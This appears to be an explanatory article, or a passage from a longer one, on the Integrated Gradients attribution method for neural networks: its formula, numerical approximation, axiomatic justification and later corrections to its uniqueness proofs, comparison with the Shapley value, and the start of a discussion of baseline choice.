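# Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline input

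## What does Integrated Gradients compute?

Integrated Gradients is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It compares the input with a reference input and divides the difference between the network's two outputs among the input features. A feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the air pressure at one point on a map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave the method its standard form, and people have since applied it to images, text, molecules and weather forecasts.

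Integrated Gradients computes an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one for each input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The network is a function F that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a single number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a fireboat, or a temperature in degrees. If the network has many outputs, the user picks one to explain, and F computes that output. An attribution of F(x) relative to a reference input x′, called the baseline, is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ. This definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and different attribution methods define it differently.

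Attribution is straightforward for a linear model. If F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, then moving from x′ to x changes the output by the sum of the terms wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), each of which involves only one feature. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, treat these terms as the canonical attributions, which any method for nonlinear models should reproduce when the model is linear.

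### Gradients and saturation

A deep network has no single weight for each feature, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. The closest counterpart is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. Standard software computes the gradient of a deep network in one backward pass, so an obvious first attempt at attribution is Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature by its partial derivative at the input. This is the linear formula with the gradient in place of the weights and zero as an unstated baseline.

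Input×Gradient fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Only x changed, so x should receive the whole of the 1. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so Input×Gradient attributes 0 to x.

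This is called saturation. The output has stopped responding to a feature, so the gradient is near zero even though the feature mattered. Saturation is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), a forerunner of the 2017 paper, measured it in Inception, an image-recognition network. The authors took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, scaled each one from black up to full brightness, and recorded the network's score for its top label along the way. Every curve flattened, most of them by the time the image reached a fifth of its brightness. The raw scores and the activity of the layers in between flattened too, so the cause cannot only be softmax, the last step of the network, which turns raw scores into probabilities. The authors guess that gradients saturate only after training, when the network has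 learned a feature well and a typical input sits far from the decision boundary.

Two photographs show the practical effect. Inception labelled the first "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction cannot have depended on them. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a plain-language account on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, includes the second photograph, of a fireboat, which scored 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel value by its gradient and adding up the results gives 0.000046, which leaves almost all of the score unexplained.

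### The formula

The brightness curves also suggest a remedy, which is to use the gradients from the part of the curve where the output was still moving. Integrated Gradients draws a straight line from the baseline to the input, x′ + α(x − x′) with α running from 0 to 1, and computes for each feature

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient at points between the baseline and the input. These points are called intermediate inputs. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the intermediate inputs are dimmed copies of the photograph.

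The first factor, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. A feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, however sensitive the network may be to it. The second factor is the average of the partial derivative along the line (an integral over an interval of length 1 is an average). Butler and colleagues call this average a nonlinear analogue of a linear model's weight. For a linear model, the derivative equals wᵢ everywhere, so the average is the weight itself and the formula returns wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Each attribution has the units of the output, so if F is a temperature in degrees, the attributions are in degrees. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the output relative to the baseline, and a negative one means that it lowered the output.

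In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1.

That is the whole change in the output, and the same accounting works for any number of features. Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). To derive it, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). The chain rule gives

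dg/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of dg/dα from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term produces the attribution of one feature after another, and therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The argument requires F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. ReLU networks have kinks, but a line normally crosses them at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. Any smooth path from x′ to x, straight or curved, gives attributions with the same total, but different paths usually divide that total differently among the input features. The 2017 paper uses further axioms to justify the straight line.

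When the baseline output is close to zero, the attributions add up to roughly the prediction itself. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example from a language model that predicts the next word. The model assigned "than" a probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more". The attributions were −0.1814 for "the", −0.1363 for "shareholders", 0.1890 for "claimed" and 0.6609 for "more". They total 0.5322, which differs from the prediction by a small numerical error. The attribution for "more" is larger than the prediction because "the" and "shareholders" have negative attributions. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009, which has the wrong sign, since "more" so often comes before "than".

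In a two-variable example, the function F = x₁·x₂ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 6 at the input (2, 3). The intermediate inputs are the points (2α, 3α).

- For x₁, the partial derivative is x₂, which equals 3α on the line. Its average is 3/2. Multiplied by the distance 2, this gives 3.
- For x₂, the partial derivative is x₁, which equals 2α on the line. Its average is 1. Multiplied by the distance 3, this gives 3.

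The total is 6, as it should be. Input×Gradient would use the derivatives at the input, 3 and 2, and give 6 to each variable, for a total of 12. So these derivatives can overstate a variable's contribution as well as miss it.

The example also shows a limit that more accurate numerical computation will not remove. The linear function 1.5x₁ + x₂, with the same baseline and input, produces the same attributions of 3 and 3, even though its variables contribute independently, whereas neither variable in the product has any effect while the other stays at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that attributions cannot represent such interactions, and they saw this as a limit of any method that assigns scores to single features.

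### Approximating the integral

For most networks nobody can solve the integral on paper, so software replaces it with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

In code, this is a short loop that builds the m intermediate inputs, computes the gradient at each, averages the results and multiplies by x − x′. Each gradient evaluation covers all features at once. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on banks' loss forecasts, therefore puts the computation at m times that of one gradient, which does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

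Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation model. They also told developers to check each result for completeness by comparing the total of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′), and to increase the number of steps if the two disagree.

In the product example, a sum with m steps gives each variable 3(1 + 1/m) instead of 3, so the total is 6.3 at 20 steps and 6.02 at 300. The error is proportional to 1/m, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same rate for a variant of the method on synthetic data. The sum is too large because it uses the gradient at the far end of each interval, where the gradient is largest in this example. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, gives exactly 3 for each variable here,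 even with a single interval.

How many steps a real model needs varies a great deal. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, ran the method on some 40,000 ImageNet photographs that a later version of Inception had classified correctly. They report the gap between the sum of the attributions and F(x) − F(x′), relative to the latter:

| Steps | Relative gap |
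|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% |
| 32 | 37.4% |
| 64 | 16.6% |
| 128 | 6.6% |

Even 128 steps miss the 5% target, though 128 is well within the range that the 2017 paper recommends. This is because the gradient changes fastest at about α = 0.1, where the picture first becomes bright enough for the network to classify, and most equally spaced points fall elsewhere. Choosing the points to suit the model cut the gap at 16 steps to 40.4% but made almost no difference at 128 steps.

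The 2017 range is best taken as a starting point, because other models have been explained with far fewer or far more steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which describes a tool for explaining graph-based models of the Earth system, reports that 4 steps recover 99.42% of the change in a temperature prediction, and it suggests 8 for users with their own graphics processor. *XU-RS* (2026), which studies language models, compares prompts with 128 references in its final calculation, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five.

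The completeness check tests only the sum of the attributions, so errors in individual features can cancel, as when one attribution is too high by 0.2 and another is too low by 0.2. Swain and Singhi point out that the gap is therefore only a lower bound on the true error. Measuring the true error requires the exact integral, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute it for networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs. Such a network is piecewise linear. The line from baseline to input crosses a finite number of linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each, so adding up their contributions gives the exact integral.

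They tried this on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with black as the baseline. When they chose the number of steps by the completeness check, as the 2017 paper recommends, the attributions differed from the exact ones by 25%, 24% and 45% on average. To come reliably within 5% of the exact values, the usual sum needed about 137, 150 and 269 steps, leaving aside outliers that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule needed about 92, 92 and 223. Even on these small networks, exact computation took up to 14,000 gradients per image on average, so it is more suitable for calibrating the number of steps than for routine use. A precaution that takes less computation is to compute the attributions twice, with m and with 2m steps, and check whether individual values change. *GNN-VIEW* reports the correlation between two such runs alongside the completeness gap.

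One can also design the network so that the integral can be computed exactly. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, replace ReLUs with quadratic functions, so that the gradient along the line is a polynomial of known degree. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule for placing and weighting the points, then gives the exact integral, using 8 points for their four-block network. On five benchmarks, the network's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary network's. The result is no longer guaranteed to be exact if the calculation includes a ReLU or a softmax, which rules out most networks in use. Feng and colleagues also note that an exact integral may not agree with a human-interpretable ground truth.

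### Origins and first applications

Integrated Gradients uses essentially the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Economists use the rule to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Each participant pays their final demand multiplied by its average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their final levels. These payments add up to the total cost. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced the participants with features and the cost function with the network, and they allowed the line to start from any baseline instead of only zero.

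"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applied Integrated Gradients to five networks. On ImageNet photographs, with a black image as baseline, the attributions picked out the distinctive parts of objects better than Input×Gradient did. On a network that grades diabetic eye disease from pictures of the retina, they fell on a few pixels that looked like lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside. A third network sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for. The attributions recovered familiar rules, such as "how many" calling for a number, and suggested a new one for "total number". They also showed that the network was treating the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In the translation model, the German "morgen" drew mostly on the English "morning". These are judgements by eye on examples the authors selected, and the authors said they could think of no empirical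 test that would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution.

The fifth application is more convincing, because anyone can confirm the cause of an odd attribution from the network's design. The task was to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. According to the fuller account from 2016, an architecture called W1N2 gave several carbon atoms in the same molecule an identical attribution of 0.0043, although one was bonded to an oxygen atom and another was not. A chemist would expect that difference to matter. W1N2 had only one convolution layer, the kind that mixes information about an atom with information about its neighbours. With so little mixing, any two atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically. The network still predicted well, so its accuracy did not reveal the flaw.

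The straight line from the baseline to the input can pass through points that are not possible inputs. The chemistry networks encode an atom as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for its element. Halfway to an all-zero baseline, that 1 becomes 0.5, which describes no atom. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that such inputs encode no valid molecule, but defended using them because the network treats its inputs as continuous numbers and every value stays between 0 and 1. These inputs lie off the data manifold, which is the set of inputs that can occur and is usually a thin part of the whole input space. A straight line between two realistic inputs can also leave the manifold.

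## Which axioms lead to Integrated Gradients, and how strong is the proof?

In the attribution literature, an axiom is a property that any good attribution method should have. Sundararajan and colleagues could not check an attribution against a known right answer, so they chose a set of axioms and argued that it leads to Integrated Gradients. The method satisfies them all, but the argument that it is the only one to do so has gaps, which later authors needed further axioms to close.

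### The axioms

Sensitivity (a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this requirement when the output has saturated, as with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Integrated Gradients satisfies it because of completeness. The unchanged features all get zero, so the changed feature must get the whole difference in output.

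Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older explanation methods, fail Sensitivity (a) as well. Both send a signal backwards from the output to the features, and both block the signal at a ReLU if it is negative. Sundararajan and colleagues give this small network as a counterexample:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

With x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Both methods still attribute zero to x₂ because they discard the negative signal that reaches ReLU(x₂).

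Sensitivity (b), also called the dummy axiom, requires that a feature get zero attribution if the function doesn't depend on it. Popular methods can break this axiom. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives an example using a version of the Shapley value, an attribution that averages a feature's effect over all orders in which one can switch the features on. In this version, switching a feature on means averaging the model's output over the training examples that share the feature's value. The model is y², but the training data also contain a second feature, x. In one rare example both features equal 5, a value that neither takes anywhere else. The model outputs 25 for this example, compared with an average of about 2.5. Knowing either x = 5 or y = 5 is enough to identify the example, so the method splits the difference of 22.5 equally and attributes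 11.25 to x, which the model never uses.

A fairness auditor could wrongly conclude from such a result that the model relies on a forbidden feature. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The method gave non-zero attributions to the seven of its ten features that had no influence on the prediction.

Linearity requires that if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. At the input (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, x₁·x₂ has the attributions (3, 3) and x₁ has (2, 0), so x₁·x₂ + x₁ must have (5, 3). The axiom is useful for ensembles, which average the outputs of several models.

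Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as when a model uses only their sum. Symmetry-Preservation requires two symmetric features to get equal attributions if they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. For example, if symmetric features x₁ and x₂ both go from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the input, they must get equal attributions. If x₂ goes from 0 to 2 instead, the axiom doesn't apply.

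Implementation Invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network f with another one:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and in that region both networks output 0. So f and g are the same function. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the output stays at 0 for the first half and then rises. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes 3 × ½ = 1.5 to x₁ and −1 × ½ = −0.5 to x₂ for both networks.

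DeepLIFT, which also uses a baseline, replaces each unit's gradient with the change in the unit's output between the baseline and the actual input, divided by the change in the unit's own input. It then multiplies these ratios through the layers.

- In f, the expression inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. The attributions are 1.5 and −0.5.
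- In g, the expression inside goes from 0 to 1 and so does the output, so the ratio is 1. The term ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 2 and ReLU(x₂) by 1, so the attributions are 2 and −1.

The chain rule guarantees that gradients multiply correctly through any arrangement of layers, but it does not hold for these ratios. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of one layer after another until it reaches the features. Sundararajan and colleagues report that it also gives f and g different attributions.

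Sundararajan and Najmi describe a similar failure in Deep SHAP, a method that applies the Shapley value layer by layer. For the product x₁·x₂·x₃, with all three features going from 0 to 1, Deep SHAP attributes ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first. This also breaks Symmetry-Preservation, whereas Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ to each feature. The random starting values alone can determine which of two equivalent sets of parameters training reaches, so there is good reason to require, as the 2017 paper does, that both sets give the same attributions. A reader who wants to know how a network computes its answer, and not only which function it computes, has less reason to accept Implementation Invariance.

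### From the axioms to paths

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but one could also integrate along a curve. A path γ gives each feature i a value γᵢ(t) for every t from 0 to 1, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. A path method attributes to feature i

∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(t)) / ∂xᵢ] × [dγᵢ/dt] dt

This expression adds up the changes in the output caused by movement in feature i. On the straight line, dγᵢ/dt is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the expression becomes the Integrated Gradients formula. A path is monotone if each feature moves in only one direction.

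Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the effect of the path with the function x₁·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). In a unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas add up to 1, the change in the output. The diagonal gives ½ to each feature. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ runs along the bottom and right edges of the square, so it gives everything to x₂.

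All path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, Sensitivity (b) and Implementation Invariance, provided that F has derivatives along the path. Lerma and Lucas point out that this condition is stricter than differentiability almost everywhere, which the 2017 paper described as sufficient. For example, max(x₁, x₂) is differentiable almost everywhere but has no partial derivatives where x₁ = x₂. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of such points, so Integrated Gradients is undefined along it.

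Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed the converse, which is more ambitious: only path methods satisfy these four axioms. They did not prove this themselves but relied on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem does not apply to neural networks. Friedman's functions are costs that are zero when nobody demands anything, never fall when somebody demands more, and have continuous derivatives. Nobody's share of the cost can be negative. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and Sensitivity (b) if and only if it is a weighted average of one or more monotone path methods. But a network's output can fall when a feature rises, its attributions can be negative, and a network with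 ReLUs does not have continuous derivatives.

The claim is false for networks. A counterexample is F = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0), and a path along three sides of the unit square.

- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), the output stays at 0 and neither feature gets anything.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), the output rises to 1 and x₁ gets 1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), the output falls back to 0 and x₂ gets −1.

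The attributions are (1, −1). They add up to 0, as they should, and this path method satisfies all four axioms. But x₂ has the same value in the input and the baseline, so it would stay constant on a monotone path and both features would get 0. An average of monotone path methods therefore cannot produce these attributions.

To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If F never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, no feature may have a negative attribution. In the counterexample, the output stays at 0 along the bottom edge, so it never falls, and the attribution of −1 violates the axiom.

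With this axiom, Friedman's result carries over to networks with continuous derivatives. The proof shifts and reflects the axes so that the baseline becomes zero and the input becomes positive. It then adds a linear function to F, steep enough that the sum never decreases when a feature increases. The sum then behaves like a cost function, so Friedman's theorem covers it. By linearity, subtracting the linear function's attributions gives the attributions for F. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the theorem to networks with ReLUs, provided that almost all of the paths spend zero total time on the kinks.

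Non-decreasing positivity is a reasonable demand on attributions to input features, but less obviously so on attributions to hidden neurons. As the input moves along a straight line, a hidden neuron's activity can rise and then fall, so a method that attributes an output to hidden neurons may reasonably follow a non-monotone path. In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether any method that satisfies the four original axioms must at least be an average of path methods, if non-monotone paths are allowed.

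### From paths to the straight line

Many path methods satisfy the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it is the simplest path and because, according to their theorem, Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that features i and j both go from 0 to 1 along a monotone path but do not keep in step, so that at some moment γᵢ is greater than γⱼ. Take the longest stretch of the path around that moment on which γᵢ stays ahead. At the start of this stretch the two features have a common value a, and at its end they have a common value b. Now choose a function that equals xᵢ·xⱼ on the stretch and is constant before and after it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use

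F(x) = ReLU(xᵢxⱼ − a²) − ReLU(xᵢxⱼ − b²) + a²

The function is symmetric in the two features, so they should get equal attributions. But on the stretch the derivative with respect to xᵢ is γⱼ, the smaller value, and the derivative with respect to xⱼ is γᵢ, the larger one. Therefore

∫ γⱼ dγᵢ < ∫ γᵢ dγᵢ = (b² − a²)/2 = ∫ γⱼ dγⱼ < ∫ γᵢ dγⱼ

The far-left expression is the attribution of xᵢ and the far-right expression is the attribution of xⱼ. They are unequal, which contradicts the axiom. In the picture of the unit square, the path dips below the diagonal, so the area under it is smaller than the area above it.

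The original proof has the same structure, but its function is not well defined, a mistake that is easy to repair. The function is supposed to equal 0 wherever the smaller of the two features is at most a, and (b − a)² wherever the larger is at least b, but Lerma and Lucas noticed that both conditions can hold at the same point.

A more serious problem is that the proof only covers features that share both a baseline value and an input value. With a black baseline, it follows that two equally bright pixels must brighten together. It doesn't follow that a bright pixel and a dim one must move in proportion, and a straight line requires that. Lerma and Lucas constructed a family of paths that are straight wherever the axiom applies and curved elsewhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler family:

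γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), both exponents are 1, so the path is the diagonal. Between (0, 0) and (1, ½), the exponent for x₂ is ¼, and x₂ covers more than half of its distance in the first tenth of the path. For the function x₁·x₂, this second path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 to each. Both methods preserve symmetry and need only one path, so the 2017 theorem is false as stated. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and don't think it is a reason to give up the straight line.

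Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger version of the symmetry axiom that also covers features with different values, but found that other paths satisfy it too. They ruled out the other paths with affine scale invariance, an axiom from the cost-sharing literature. It requires a feature's attribution to stay the same when the feature's units or zero point change and the model is adjusted to match. For example, a model that takes temperatures in Celsius should attribute as much to temperature as the equivalent model in Fahrenheit.

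Measuring x₂ in units half as large turns the input (1, ½) into (1, 1). Both features now go from 0 to 1, so symmetry requires the path to be the diagonal. Converting back to the old units turns the diagonal into the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, ½). The same conversion works for any baseline and any input, so Integrated Gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms.

### Four characterisations

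This is one of four sets of axioms that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use to characterise Integrated Gradients in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. For each set, they prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies it.

| Characterisation by | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Linearity, completeness, Sensitivity (b), non-decreasing positivity, Symmetry-Preservation, affine scale invariance; the method must use a single path |
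| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, Sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity; for networks with ReLUs, also non-decreasing positivity or a modified form of symmetric monotonicity |
| Monomials | Linearity, a rule for products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations |

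Proportionality applies when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. It requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value. For example, if several people invest in a fund whose return depends only on the total invested, each should receive a return in proportion to their investment. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models. A model's features are often different kinds of quantity, such as age and blood pressure, and a rule based on their sum is hard to justify.

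Symmetric monotonicity compares two features, possibly in two different functions. Suppose that, everywhere between the baseline and the input, F responds to xᵢ no more strongly than G responds to xⱼ. Then the attribution of xᵢ in F, divided by the change in xᵢ from the baseline to the input, must not exceed the attribution of xⱼ in G divided by the change in xⱼ. If a feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, its attribution must be zero.

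For example, let F = x₁·x₂ and G = x₂²/2, with a baseline of zero and the input (2, 3). The derivative of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, and so is the derivative of G with respect to x₂. By the axiom, the two features must get the same attribution per unit of distance. Only x₂ matters in G, so it gets all of G's 4.5, or 1.5 per unit. So x₁ must also get 1.5 per unit in F, or 3 in total, which is what Integrated Gradients gives. The proof repeats this step to cover all polynomials and then approximates other functions by polynomials. This is probably the most persuasive of the four sets of axioms for machine learning, since it involves neither paths nor sums of features and rests on how strongly the output responds.

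The characterisation by monomials begins with products of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂. With a baseline of zero and the input (2, 2), the output is 2¹⁰¹. Integrated Gradients attributes 100/101 of this to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take division in proportion to the exponents as an axiom. They also require that the attributions of a function's Taylor approximations, which are polynomials, converge to the attributions of the function. The result holds only for functions that have such approximations, which excludes ReLU networks. But Integrated Gradients for a ReLU network is the limit of Integrated Gradients for smoothed copies of it, as long as the parts of the straight line from baseline to input that lie on kinks have zero total length. The axiom about exponents comes close to assuming the conclusion,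 since it already fixes the attributions for every polynomial, but it makes clear what a user of the method accepts.

### Comparison with the Shapley value

The characterisation by symmetry requires the method to use a single path. Without this condition, the Shapley value would qualify too. To compute it, one starts at the baseline and switches the features to their input values one at a time, gives each feature the change in output that its switch produces, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Each order is a path along the edges of a box, so the Shapley value is an average of n! monotone path methods, where n is the number of features.

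Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on the function min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Points on the straight line between them have the form (t, 3t), so the output always equals x₁ and Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can switch from their baseline values to their input values. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ switches, so x₂ gets 1. If x₂ switches first, x₁ gets 1. The average is (½, ½).

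Both answers have merit. Integrated Gradients identifies x₁ as the bottleneck, while the Shapley value reflects that the output would be 0 if either feature had stayed at its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

The example also shows a weakness of Integrated Gradients. At the input (1, 1.01) it attributes everything to x₁, and at (1.01, 1) everything to x₂, although the two inputs are almost the same. The Shapley value gives ½ to each feature in both cases. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the attributions can be this unstable for networks with ReLU or max functions. They also show that the attributions change gradually if the gradient does, at a rate limited by the gradient's size and how fast it varies.

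In large networks, Integrated Gradients takes less computation than averaging over the orders in which features can be switched from baseline to input. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which gives 10,000! orders, too many to evaluate. One can sample orders at random, but each takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than Integrated Gradients usually needs.

The two methods are still closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature into m small steps and treat each step as a separate feature. The Shapley value then averages over random walks through a fine grid between baseline and input. As m grows, the walks concentrate around the straight line between the two points, and for a smooth function the result approaches Integrated Gradients. The methods therefore differ in whether each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value in one step or gradually.

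Sundararajan and Najmi consider methods that satisfy linearity, Sensitivity (b), Symmetry-Preservation and affine scale invariance, along with some technical conditions. Of these, only Integrated Gradients also satisfies proportionality, and only the Shapley value with a baseline also satisfies demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature's value must not lower its attribution.

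Simple functions show that each method fails an axiom the other satisfies. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, when x₁ rises from 1 to 4 and x₂ stays at 3, the output rises from 1 to 3. Integrated Gradients lowers the attribution of x₁ from 1 to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller feature, while the Shapley value raises it from ½ to 1½. To show that the Shapley value fails proportionality, Sundararajan and Najmi use (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the 5 to 1 ratio that proportionality requires. The Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46.

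Both uniqueness results also needed a repair. Sundararajan and Najmi derived them by rewriting any attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems, and Lundstrom and colleagues found a counterexample to this step. Their counterexample has one feature and sets its attribution to F(x′) − F(x), the change in the output with the wrong sign. This attribution satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, but it assigns a negative share of a rising cost, so it cannot come from cost sharing. Requiring non-decreasing positivity excludes it and makes the step valid.

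The word "unique" can therefore mislead in this literature. A uniqueness proof shows that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms, but people can reasonably accept different lists. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method. They recommend using the less common axioms, such as proportionality or symmetric monotonicity, to decide whether Integrated Gradients suits a particular application.

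### What the axioms leave open

All of these results take the baseline as given. For the function x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), Integrated Gradients gives (3, 3) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 6) with the baseline (2, 0). Both attributions add up to 6, and the method satisfies every axiom above with either baseline, so the axioms provide no reason to prefer one.

The difficulty remains when authors propose new axioms. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post by an AI safety organisation, argues for using Integrated Gradients between the hidden layers of a network. A hidden layer's activity is a vector that can be described in any coordinate system, so the post adds an axiom about rotation. If the axes are turned so that the vector lies along one of them, that axis should get the whole attribution. The post sketches a proof that only the straight line achieves this, but the proof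 relies on Friedman's theorem without the 2022 correction. Zero and the average activity over the training data are both natural baselines. But a layer's average output usually differs from its output at the average input, so with averages as baselines the attributions no longer add up consistently from layer to layer. Apollo Research concludes that it has no principled way to choose a baseline. One commenter on the post rejects completeness itself, saying that nobody needs this property.

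The axioms also don't depend on which inputs can occur. Implementation Invariance applies only to networks that agree on all inputs, including impossible ones. Suppose that two sensors, with readings x₁ and x₂, always show the same value, and that one network outputs x₁ while another outputs x₂. Their predictions will be identical on every observed case. Yet at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, Sensitivity (b) and completeness require the attributions (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second.

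The same holds for the intermediate inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi argue in favour of Integrated Gradients that its dimmed copies of a picture are more realistic than the mixtures of black pixels and picture pixels that the Shapley value uses. Integrated Gradients has this advantage because photographs stay recognisable when dimmed. In the chemistry network, the straight line passes through half-atoms, yet the attributions computed from them still satisfy every axiom.

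## Why does the method need a baseline, and what makes a baseline neutral?

The axioms leave the choice of baseline open, but even a very simple model needs one, because a contribution is a difference between two predictions. Suppose a shop predicts its daily sales of cold drinks, in crates, as 10 + 0.5T, where T is the temperature in °C. At 20 °C, the prediction is 20 crates. Compared with a day at 0 °C, the temperature added 10 crates. Compared with an average day at 12 °C, it added 4, and compared with a day at 30 °C, it removed 5.

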